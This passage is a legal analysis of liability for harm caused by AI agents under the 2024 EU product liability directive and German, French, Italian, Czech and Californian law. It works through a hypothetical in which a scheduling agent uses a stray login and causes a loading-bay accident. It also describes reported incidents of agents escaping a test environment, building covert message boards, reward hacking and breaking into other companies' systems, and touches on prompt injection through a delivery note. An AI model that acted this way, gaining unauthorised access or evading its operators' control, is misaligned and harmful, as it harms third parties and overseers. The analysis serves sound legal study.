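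Comparing the agent with other agents is closer to what the German court did with airbags. In US law the claimant typically has to show that a safer, practical and affordable alternative design existed. The worker's expert might recreate the situation, run it fifty times on the builder's agent and on three competing agents, and repeat the test with a filter that rejects any login the customer has not approved. If the filter stops the intrusion and costs little, the case is strong. Showing that a better agent exists is not enough, because article 7 rules out finding a defect for that reason alone. The tests would also cost a good part of the €60,000 at stake, and they may not reproduce a rare act.

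The fleet's record has a statistical weakness, although it looks the most scientific. If a builder observes no intrusions in 10,000 independent test runs, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 50,000 tasks a day, that allows for up to about 15 intrusions daily. A court would also have to decide what rate is acceptable, and nobody publishes how often human dispatchers break into booking systems, though the number is presumably small.

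An average error rate also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes an agent makes. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that the nature of an AI's errors matters as well as their frequency, and that developers study it too rarely. This seems right for agents. Misreading a smudged delivery date is an error of skill, and it makes sense to compare an agent's rate of such errors with that of people or competing products. Using a stranger's password is a different kind of failure, and the human standard suits it here as it does under the rules on helpers. The public is entitled to expect that a commercial product won't do this, so a good average should not relieve the manufacturer of liability when it does.

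No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules, and a judge could reasonably prefer the airbag approach. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the builder could have blocked the login, which the test case does not specify.

### Disclosure of evidence and presumptions

All three yardsticks require some evidence that the worker does not have. Article 9 of the European Union directive lets a claimant ask the court to order disclosure of such evidence, but the claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The booking records would probably meet this requirement, because they show that the wholesaler's agent changed the queue shortly before the accident.

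The worker could then ask for the agent's logs, the builder's tests for unauthorised access and its reports of similar incidents at other customers. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also require the builder to present the material in an understandable form, which matters because a raw log of an agent's work may run to thousands of pages. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* warns that translating technical material for judges will be slow and expensive, and that disputes over trade secrets will add to the uncertainty.

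The directive's disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the case. If the worker sues only the builder, the rules do not cover the wholesaler's settings and messages, although national procedure may offer a way to get them. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants. Even so, in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, called for procedural fairness in connection with the German bill's disclosure sections.

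Article 10 then sets out when a court must presume a defect:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

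The first gives the builder a good reason to keep its logs and hand them over. The second is of little use to the cold-store victims for now, because the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply and probably would not cover the agent. The third suits malfunction better than misalignment. An agent that scrambles every booking in the system has obviously malfunctioned, but it is harder to say that of one that quietly moves its owner's lorries to the front, because it has worked from the owner's point of view.

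The worker's best hope is therefore the presumption for difficult cases. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. But the directive sets no percentage for "likely". A German judge, who normally has to be convinced, may interpret the word differently from an Italian judge until the EU's Court of Justice rules on its meaning.

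The court also presumes causation if the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it. A lorry hitting a worker is not an obvious consequence of a stolen login, so the worker may again need the rule for difficult cases.

Bird & Bird's lawyers conclude that the presumptions effectively shift the burden of proof to the defendant. This is true once a presumption applies, because the builder must then rebut it. However, the aim stated in the recitals for difficult cases is to ease proof while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". A claimant who suspects a defect but can prove only that an accident happened will still lose.

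### Why the directive leaves out 90% of the loss

Only natural persons can claim under the European Union directive, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes.

| Victim | Loss | Recoverable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
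| Cold-store worker | €60,000 | €60,000 | Personal injury |
| Private person | €5,000 | €5,000 | Private property |
| Fish importer | €200,000 | Nothing | Business property |
| Catering company | €400,000 | Nothing | Pure economic loss |
| Total | €665,000 | €65,000 | |

The victims together recover about 10% of their losses. The private person recovers slightly more than under the 1985 rules, which excluded the first €500 of property damage. The worker can also claim for psychological injury if it is medically recognised, and for pain and suffering where national law allows. A fishmonger who used the same van for deliveries and family holidays could claim for damage to the van, because its use was partly private. The importer's stock had no private use, so the importer could not claim for it even if it were an individual rather than a company.

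The directive does not cover pure economic loss, whoever suffers it. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, which warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses. If a defect causes such an agent to empty a savings account, the customer has no claim under the directive, having lost money but suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data. This may be one of the more common ways for an agent to harm a private person.

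National law could fill some of this gap. The French rules that implement the 1985 directive also cover business property, and the Court of Justice accepted that extension in 2009. If France keeps it, the importer could recover its €200,000 there from the builder. In Germany the importer could bring a fault claim against the builder, which a 1968 decision makes somewhat easier. In that case, a farmer had lost more than 4,000 hens after a vet gave them contaminated vaccine, and the Federal Court of Justice required the manufacturer to prove that it was not to blame. The importer would still have to prove the defect, without the benefit of the directive's disclosure rules.

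In a 2025 study for the European Parliament that recommended a single responsible operator, Bertolini severely criticises the directive's record on compensation, and one heading refers to "the failure of the PLD". This seems too harsh for bodily injury, because the worker now has a realistic claim that doesn't depend on anybody's carelessness. But it is hard to disagree with Bertolini about the harm agents are likely to do to businesses.

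### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

The wholesaler is normally just a user. The directive doesn't make users liable, however badly they behave, so the wholesaler that carelessly gave its agent an open browser faces claims only under national law. Its position changes if it does some of the manufacturer's work.

| What the wholesaler does | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Connects the agent to its order book and types instructions | User |
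| Switches on an unrestricted browser that the builder offers as an option | User |
| Retrains the model on its own records with the builder's approval | Usually a user |
| Disables the builder's block on unknown logins, against the builder's terms | Probably a manufacturer |
| Builds its own scheduling agent on a model it pays for | Manufacturer |
| Sells the agent to other firms under its own name | Manufacturer |

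The fourth case depends on whether disabling the block was a substantial modification. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Whether a change is substantial depends first on product-safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Disabling the block clearly increases the risk, but the wholesaler could argue that the agent's performance and purpose have not changed.

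Retraining is the most difficult case. If the builder authorises it, the change remains within the builder's control, and the wholesaler does not become a manufacturer. But under recital 18, which deals with adding components and services to a product, merely making something technically possible is not consent. A builder that advertises a retraining tool and checks the results has surely consented, while one that only leaves the model's settings accessible probably has not. In cases between these, much may depend on the wording of the contract, which the injured worker has never seen.

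Oddly, the definition also means that the more changes a builder foresees in its risk assessment, the fewer of its customers can become manufacturers. A builder with a thin assessment may therefore share liability with some of its customers. Victims might need disclosure to learn whom they should have sued.

A firm that builds its own agent can be liable as the manufacturer. The directive covers people who develop a product for their own use, and it defines "putting into service" to include the first commercial use of a product that was never on the market. A wholesaler that built its own agent and used it in its business would fit both definitions. It would be both operator and manufacturer, and if the agent was defective, it would owe the worker and the private person €65,000 even if it had been careful. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reassures small businesses that using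 AI internally does not make them manufacturers. That is right when somebody else made the tool, as in the paper's example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT.

The recitals exempt repairs and other work that does not substantially modify a product. An IT company that provides only ordinary technical services, such as installing the agent and connecting it to the wholesaler's systems, would therefore normally fall outside the regime.

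### National law in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. The German Bundestag scheduled its vote on the government's bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). It passed the bill that day, and the act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The act applies from 9 December and is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

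Austria is late in replacing its product liability act of 1988. On 23 October, its justice ministry sent parliament a draft act (151/ME) that would replace the 1988 act completely. The consultation closed on 12 November, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

It is less clear whether France, Italy and the Czech Republic will meet the deadline, so a claimant there would need to check whether a new act is in force. Until a new act takes effect, the older provisions remain in force: articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the French Civil Code, articles 114 to 127 of the Italian Consumer Code, and sections 2939 to 2943 of the Czech Civil Code.

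The old rules will matter for years even in countries that adopt the new ones on time, because they continue to apply to products already on the market. They cover the agent that the wholesaler bought in November 2026, unless it is later substantially modified. If the builder's update or the AI system's own learning substantially changes the agent, the directive treats the result as a product marketed on the date of the change. A routine bug fix would leave the agent under the old law, but a new model with new abilities and new risks might bring it under the new one.

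The new directive covers products marketed after 9 December and the old one covers those marketed before it, so on a literal reading neither covers a product marketed on that day. The Austrian draft avoids this gap by starting with products marketed after 8 December.

Suppose the accident happens in Austria in January 2027, with an agent marketed in mid-December, and parliament has still not transposed the directive. The worker cannot rely on the directive against the builder, because an untransposed directive does not impose duties on private parties. The Austrian court must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it can, but it may not contradict the statute's wording. The 1988 act defines a product as a movable physical thing, a definition that fits a program running in the cloud poorly. A Czech court would find this easier, since Czech law accepts intangible things.

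If interpretation fails, the worker can seek damages from the state. The Court of Justice has allowed such claims since 1991 where a directive was meant to give individuals rights and the state's breach caused their loss. The breach must also be sufficiently serious, and the court held in 1996 that taking no measures to implement the directive by the deadline is serious enough. The worker would have to show that the claim against the builder would have succeeded under the directive, which includes proving the defect, and could then claim the €60,000 from the Republic of Austria.

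## Whether "nobody could have foreseen it" is a defence

After the accident at the cold store, the wholesaler and the agent builder will probably both say that nobody could have known a scheduling program would log in to another company's computer. Even if a judge believes them, how much this helps them depends on the type of claim. In a fault claim, it can help show that the defendant took enough care. If the claim is based on custody or a dangerous operation, the defendant usually has to prove that an outside event caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the manufacturer would have to prove that science could not have revealed the defect.

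### What a careful operator has to foresee

A German court finds negligence only if the defendant could have foreseen and avoided the injury. The defendant need not have been able to foresee the details, as long as a careful person would have recognised that somebody might get hurt in roughly this way. Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code (BGB), only the injury itself must be foreseeable, not everything that follows from it. If the wholesaler should have expected a collision at the loading bay, it also pays for the worker's unexpected complications in hospital.

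French and Italian law limit damages to foreseeable loss only in contract, with exceptions for serious misconduct. Neither country applies that limit to tort. If the spoiled fish is bluefin tuna worth ten times the usual price, the wholesaler cannot reduce the damages by arguing that it expected cheaper fish.

Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable business in the defendant's position would know. They would not expect a food wholesaler to read technical reports about language models, but it should read the builder's manual, and by December 2026 its managers have probably seen one or two headlines about agents breaking into other companies. A court would expect more of an IT-services company, and would take into account anything a defendant actually knew.

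The careful wholesaler can hardly plead that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, because it had told the agent not to enter other firms' systems and had set an alert for unusual bookings. Its better defence, which succeeds under fault liability, is that it foresaw the risk and took every reasonable precaution.

### Consequences too remote to count

A defendant can also argue that the harm was too remote from what it did. Germany's adequacy test excludes consequences that conduct causes only in very peculiar and improbable circumstances. In a 1951 case about an accident in a ship lock, the Federal Court of Justice judged probability from the position of an "optimal observer" at the time, who also had any special knowledge the defendant had. Such an observer knows far more than a food wholesaler, so the test rarely helps defendants. For example, it is not very peculiar for a changed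 booking to send a lorry into an occupied bay.

German courts also ask whether the broken duty was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The careless wholesaler could argue that password rules protect computers and data, whereas the worker was hit by a lorry. That argument would be fairly strong if the agent had only handled invoices. But the wholesaler connected the agent to a transport schedule, and one reason to restrict such an agent is that its bookings move heavy vehicles around people.

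The wholesaler has a more interesting argument, based on a 1972 case. A road accident had blocked traffic, and impatient drivers went around it over the pavement and cycle path. The Federal Court of Justice held that the person who caused the accident did not have to pay for the damaged path, because the other drivers had made their own decision. The wholesaler could argue that its agent also made its own decision. However, the drivers were not working for the defendant and the town could have sued them, whereas the agent works for the wholesaler and cannot pay damages.

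Adequacy has no real role in German strict liability. Courts ask whether the harm resulted from the special danger that the rule covers. In 1991, the Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim by a farmer whose pigs had panicked at the noise of a car crash, because the farmer's intensive methods had made the animals so sensitive that their deaths were no longer a typical risk of motoring. If a legislature or court treats an agent as dangerous because it chooses its own means, a surprising choice of means is the typical risk, and the operator's surprise would support the claim.

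### The operator's best argument

Lawyers can describe the same accident in more or less detail, and the choice nearly settles whether it was foreseeable.

| Description of the event | Foreseeable in December 2026? | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| This agent used this login on this morning, and a lorry hit this worker | No | None |
| An agent used a stray login to get around an obstacle | Yes | Keep logins out of its reach and require approval for new ones |
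| An AI system did something harmful | Yes | Not using AI |

The operator's strongest argument is that claimants will always describe the harm vaguely enough to make it seem foreseeable. For decades it has been safe to predict that "AI might do something harmful", but a manager can't work out from that prediction which precautions to take. If such general foresight were enough, fault liability would become strict liability without any decision by a legislature.

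The operator can also argue that the published incidents are poor evidence about ordinary products. OpenAI's agents broke out of hacking tests that ran without the safeguards its customers get. A wholesaler that bought a scheduling agent and tested it for two months without trouble had little reason to expect the same behaviour.

This is a serious argument, and under fault liability it should protect some operators. It would be unfair to expect a small business to anticipate something its supplier's own specialists had missed.

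Foreseeability matters in a fault claim because it determines what people should guard against. A court should therefore describe the event just precisely enough to identify a precaution, which takes less detail than defendants prefer. The description in the middle row of the table is precise enough. Keeping passwords out of the agent's documents did not require knowing which login it would find or when. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented this type of act, the operator was not at fault, even though the act was foreseeable.

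### Why the agent's choice is not an outside event

French custodians can avoid liability by proving force majeure, which in tort means an outside event that they could neither foresee nor resist. In 2018 the Cour de cassation accepted this defence from the French railway company SNCF after a man seized another person on a platform and dragged him in front of a train. No reasonable surveillance could have stopped such a sudden attack.

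A failure inside the defendant's own sphere is different. In 1964 the same court held a driver liable as custodian for an accident during an epileptic seizure. The driver had not chosen the seizure, but it came from the driver's own body. An agent's unexpected choice is similar. It arises from the system that is moving the lorries, so the person responsible for that system cannot treat the choice as an external cause.

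The fortuitous event (*caso fortuito*) that releases an Italian custodian from liability may be a natural event or the conduct of the victim or an outsider. In 2022 the combined chambers of the Court of Cassation confirmed that courts must judge unforeseeability objectively, by the normal course of events. How long a hazard has been present can also matter. Oil that a passing car spilled a minute before an accident may release the body responsible for the road, while oil that has been there all afternoon usually will not. A wholesaler could compare a sudden change in its AI agent to the fresh oil, but the oil came from an outsider, not from the thing in the custodian's care.

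The German term is *höhere Gewalt*, literally "higher force". The event must come from outside the operation, through natural forces or the acts of third parties. It must also be unforeseeable by human experience, unpreventable even with the utmost reasonable care, and not so frequent that the operator has to accept it. Until 2002 vehicle keepers had an easier defence for unavoidable events, but even that did not cover defects in the vehicle or failures of its equipment.

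The wholesaler's best reply is that the agent's behaviour came from outside its business, because another company trained the model and the wholesaler never saw the training data or had any say in it. However, a haulier doesn't make its own brakes either, and courts don't treat a supplier's defective brake as an act of God. Businesses use other people's products because they benefit from them. An overnight update by the model developer looks more like an outside event, but a customer that pays for a service with automatic updates must expect the service to change.

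The operator might find it easier to show that the agent was irresistible. Axios reports that on 19 July 2026 OpenAI's agents used a recently disclosed flaw to get out of their test machine and into part of the company's cloud infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets. If OpenAI could not keep them out, a food wholesaler would have had little chance. But an irresistible event from inside the operation is still not force majeure, and it may even suggest that the operation was particularly hazardous.

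### Defects that science could not reveal

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) has no general force majeure defence, so the agent builder can't rely on one. Article 11 does provide a development-risk defence, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

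The builder's own ignorance is irrelevant, because recital 52 of the European Union directive sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge that was accessible. The EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted the old directive this way in the Commission's 1997 case against the United Kingdom. The Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know about. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 is in English and on the internet, so it would probably count as accessible.

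For this defence to succeed in German courts, the danger itself must have been undiscoverable, not just the fault in a particular product. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice refused the defence in a case about a mineral-water bottle that had exploded and injured a child, because bottlers knew that reused bottles could have hairline cracks, even though no inspection could find every one. The court's 2009 airbag judgment drew the same distinction between the specific fault in a product and the general risk that comes with its design.

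Agent builders can't tell in advance which of ten million bookings will end in a break-in, just as the bottler could not tell which bottle would explode. But they know that such agents sometimes use logins without permission. The defence would probably fail on the cold-store facts for an agent that came onto the market in mid-December 2026.

The defence could still protect a builder against a truly new type of failure. Its scope depends on what counts as knowledge. Tesauro thought that a single isolated scientific opinion about a risk could exclude the defence. AI researchers have speculated about so many disasters that the defence would almost never succeed under this standard. A sensible court would probably look for evidence, such as an experiment or an incident, or at least a prediction specific enough to test.

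The date at which knowledge is judged is also uncertain. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product came onto the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control, which might let a builder rely on the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. The recital's version makes more sense for a hosted agent. Otherwise, a builder who released an agent in December and learned of a dangerous flaw in March could leave it running and still plead in June that nobody had known of the flaw at release.

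Member states can exclude the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. Article 18 of the new directive lets states keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product, justify it by a public interest and keep it proportionate. It must also normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A country could therefore try to exclude the defence for AI agents with access to hospital systems, but would have difficulty excluding it for software in general.

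### Defects that appear after the sale

Manufacturers of ordinary goods also have a defence if they show that the defect probably did not exist when the product came onto the market. A bicycle maker, for example, is not liable for a frame that somebody bent after the sale.

Article 11(2) removes most of this defence for software by excluding defects that come from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided that this is within the manufacturer's control. A builder that hosts its agent can update it for as long as it runs, so the builder cannot rely on the argument that the agent was safe when released and became defective later. Recital 50 expressly mentions machine-learning algorithms.

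The defence is more likely to succeed for a builder that has given up control of the agent. Suppose the wholesaler runs its own copy, cut off from the builder's updates, and adds another company's tool that the builder never approved. If that tool causes the defect, the builder may well avoid liability. The builder may also avoid liability if it supplied a security update that the wholesaler did not install.

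Recital 32 keeps manufacturers liable for products able to develop unexpected behaviour, but it does not remove the development-risk defence. The two are compatible if the court treats the defect as the lack of a restraint that people were entitled to expect. The manufacturer would then have to prove that nobody could have discovered this lack, and proving that the particular act was unexpected would not be enough.

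Two further defences are narrower. A manufacturer escapes liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but no law requires builders to let agents use stray passwords. The model developer, as a component manufacturer, escapes liability if it proves that the defect was caused by the agent's design or the builder's instructions. It might point out that its model behaved well in other agents and that this builder had removed the approval step.

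### Agents that were never on the market

A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The builder of the wholesaler's agent cannot use this defence because the agent was on sale, but the defence matters a great deal for accidents in a developer's laboratory.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows the problem, although it could not have led to a claim under the new directive, because Hugging Face is a company and the events came too early. Under a correction the EU made in May 2026, the directive covers products marketed after 8 December that year. Suppose instead that a similar escape in 2027 destroys a private person's family photographs, a loss the directive does cover.

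If the escaped model was on the market, as GPT-5.6 Sol was, the developer could argue that the version it tested without safeguards was not the product it sells. If it was a research model never for sale, the photographs' owner would have to argue that the developer had put it into service, which under article 4 requires a first use "in the Union in the course of a commercial activity".

A 2001 judgment of the Court of Justice gives the owner's argument some support. A Danish hospital had made its own fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and a defective batch ruined a kidney that a man named Veedfald was due to receive from his brother. The hospital said that the fluid had never left its control, but the court held that it was in circulation because the hospital had used it to treat a patient. The court also said, however, that the defence covers uses contrary to the producer's intention, for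 example while manufacture is incomplete. A developer testing an unfinished model would rely heavily on that passage. It would also argue that a test in California is not use in the Union, even if the photographs were on a server in Paris.

Under Recital 49, a manufacturer can be excused if, for example, another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

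A developer should not escape liability just because it did not want what happened. The recital requires another person, such as a thief who copies the model, and an agent is not a person. The model also did not really leave in the Hugging Face case, because it stayed on OpenAI's computers while acting on other people's. Gori's alternative is more attractive, but it would bring a test of fault into a system meant to work without one. A developer would escape liability by showing that its security was good, and the owner of the photographs would bear the loss whenever an agent got past good security.

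The simpler solution is to use a different ground of liability. Liability for fault, custody or dangerous operations does not depend on whether a product is on the market, so it can apply when a prototype car breaks through the fence of a test track. An operator rule would therefore cover laboratory accidents that product liability may well miss.

### Warning signs and later claims of surprise

OpenAI's claim to have been surprised is weaker than it first appeared. Axios reported that in May 2026 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

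Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint in a civil suit against OpenAI, which gives more dates. On 26 June, the agents allegedly took administrator control of Artifactory, the software tool they had turned into their message board. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents soon built a new message board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

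Hindsight makes any alert look important, and a large laboratory presumably receives many that turn out to be nothing. This is a fair point about the June alert but much less persuasive about 7 July, if the dates are right. By then OpenAI had thought the problem serious enough to take a tool offline, and it was running models with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards. A court applying fault liability would not need to find that anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

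OpenAI also found that its training might have encouraged the behaviour. Some models had received rewards after exploiting a weakness in their environment, and one had copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate. This makes it harder for a developer to describe such an act as an external event.

After OpenAI's reports, other firms had notice too. Soares describes a Google test in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits list incidents including access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, and allege that the leading developers know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with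 their intentions". These are allegations by campaigners who want to stop the companies' work, but the incidents have been widely reported.

The companies' own statements are more damaging to this defence. When California sued OpenAI in November, a spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but it weakens any developer's later claim that nobody knew about the problem.

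Publishing incidents therefore makes it harder for a company and its competitors to argue that similar harm was unforeseeable. A developer might keep incidents secret to preserve that argument. Secrecy would do little to protect the developer from a finding of fault, because a court considers what the defendant actually knew. It might help other firms plead development risk, since a competitor's secret is not accessible knowledge. Legal duties to report incidents would reduce the incentive for secrecy, but only if enough of the information became public.

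### When a stranger manipulates the agent

Suppose the agent broke into the booking system because somebody had hidden an instruction in a delivery note. The cause is then external, unlike in a misalignment case, where force majeure fails because the cause is internal. The wholesaler must still show that it could not have foreseen or resisted the trick. As under Czech section 2924, that will be much easier if the technique was completely new than if it was well known.

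The builder has less room to answer the worker's claim by blaming an attacker. Under article 13 of the European Union directive, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness. The worker must still prove that the weakness made the agent less safe than people could expect, and no one can expect software to resist every attack.

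The same rule applies if the cold store was careless, for example by leaving a working password in a delivery document. The builder can't reduce the worker's €60,000 claim for that reason. Only the fault of the worker, or of someone for whom the worker is responsible, can reduce it, and workers are not responsible for their employers.

The hidden instruction could also come from another company's agent, without any human intending harm, and it would still be an outside cause for the wholesaler. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, goals spread among agents that OpenAI itself was running, and a firm cannot treat one of its own agents as an outside cause of what another does.

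### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred one version of this defence. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault, and the section does not impose strict liability. A Californian wholesaler could argue that it took care and had no reason to expect the act, but it could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence. Banning that argument would change little in Germany, where the careful wholesaler wins because it was careful and autonomy is not a separate defence. The ban would have more effect on arguments like the one that succeeded in France in 2013, when a court treated Google's search suggestion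 as the product of an automatic process.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought the first prominent test of section 1714.46 when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, and it uses section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from attributing the hacking to the agents alone. It seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access, but not damages.

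The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "knowingly" gains or causes access without permission. Section 1714.46 does not establish that knowledge. Lotz reports that LASST alleges both that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers knew or were wilfully blind. The first allegation would require the court to treat what an agent writes in its reasoning as the company's knowledge. According to the complaint, which Bot Mutiny quotes, some agents had noted that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". The second allegation is more conventional and depends on the warning signs from May to July.

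LASST's suit may end before a court interprets section 1714.46. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. The injury it claims is the dozens of staff hours spent briefing regulators and the public, which a court could find insufficient. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". There was no reported ruling by early December 2026.

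In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that figure is correct, another loss of control could hardly have surprised the company, whatever form it took.

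### The pleas in the cold-store case

In the table below, the first three answer columns cover the agent that acted on its own, and the last covers the version with a hidden instruction. The table assumes the careful wholesaler and an agent that came onto the market in mid-December 2026. For the Czech, Italian and French rules, it also assumes the court has accepted that the rule applies to the agent.

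| Ground and defendant | Nobody could foresee this act | It was an outside event | Science could not reveal the flaw | A stranger manipulated the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, wholesaler | Unnecessary, because it took care | Unnecessary | Helps to show care | Succeeds if it guarded against known tricks |
| French custody, wholesaler | Fails | Fails | No such defence | Succeeds only if unforeseeable and irresistible |
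| Italian custody, wholesaler | Fails | Fails | No such defence | Possible for a new type of attack |
| Italian article 2050, wholesaler | Probably fails | Fails | Unlikely to be enough | Possible for a new type of attack |
| Czech section 2924, wholesaler | Helps to prove care | Unnecessary if it proves care | Helps to prove care | Must still prove care |
| Czech section 2925, wholesaler | Fails | Fails | No such defence | Succeeds only if the stranger's act was unavoidable |
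| German section 7 StVG, lorry's keeper | Fails | Fails, because reversing into someone is an ordinary traffic risk | No such defence | Probably fails for the same reason |
| 2024 Product Liability Directive, agent builder | Fails if the agent was defective | No such defence | Probably fails, because the type of flaw was known | Fails if a defect made the manipulation possible |

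## Several firms behind one agent: proving cause and sharing the loss

A defendant that cannot claim the accident was unforeseeable can still blame another firm. The wholesaler will blame the agent builder, the builder will blame the model developer, and all three will blame the cold store for letting its login leak. The victims must trace their harm to the agent and then to a particular firm. If they succeed, they can usually recover their full damages from one defendant, and the firms must then settle among themselves who pays.

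### From the accident back to a firm

Courts normally start by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway (the but-for test). If nobody had changed the booking, the lorry would not have backed into that bay. But the cold store's records may show only the name of the account's rightful owner. Hugging Face knew that an agent had broken in, yet only OpenAI's own investigation established whose agent it was. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, warns that people may not know an agent was involved at all, and so cannot hold anyone accountable.

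The ground of liability determines what else the victims must prove. Under the French custody rule, they need only show that the agent played an active part in the harm. In a fault claim, they must show that the carelessness itself caused the harm. Suppose the wholesaler left the cold store's password in a shared mailbox, but a delivery document that the agent had to read contained the same password. The wholesaler could argue that the agent would have found the password anyway, so removing it from the mailbox would not have prevented the harm. In a product claim, the victims must show that the defect caused the harm, although the directive's presumptions can help them prove it.

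German judges must be convinced that the causal link exists, and a 51% probability is not enough. The leading formula comes from the Federal Court of Justice's 1970 Anastasia decision, which required enough certainty to silence doubt for practical purposes without excluding it completely. Once the claimant has proved the initial injury, a lower standard applies to the harm that followed from it. The worker must fully prove that the changed booking led to the collision, but needs to show only a clear probability that the collision led to a later back problem.

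French law also requires the causal link to be certain, but judges may infer it from serious, precise and consistent indications. In 2008 the Cour de cassation allowed people who blamed a hepatitis B vaccine for their multiple sclerosis to rely on such indications, even though scientists had not established the connection. French judges can also award compensation for a lost chance of avoiding harm, which German courts generally refuse to do.

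### What logs and reruns can prove

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that US courts treat the record of an agent's interactions as the main evidence of where it left its authorised task. In the cold-store case, a complete log would show the dispatcher's instruction, the document containing the login, when the agent used it, and whether a person had approved that step. This would settle most arguments about what happened.

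A log is weaker evidence of why the agent acted. The text a model writes before an action is not a reliable account of what inside the model produced the action, even when it reads like a motive. A log also cannot show what would have happened if one of the firms had been more careful.

An expert could try to find the cause by running the agent again, but *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* points out that the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different trials. The model version may also no longer exist. Suppose it still exists, and the expert replays the morning a thousand times in a copy of the booking system.

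| Setting | Runs in which the agent uses the login |
|---|---|
| The wholesaler's actual settings | 60 of 1,000 |
| The same, plus a written instruction not to enter other firms' systems | 30 of 1,000 |
| The same, plus a technical block on logins nobody has approved | 0 of 1,000 |

The original log shows that the agent used the login. The builder therefore cannot use the agent's proper behavior in 94% of the reruns to show that it probably did not cause the accident. Reruns are useful for judging the precautions.

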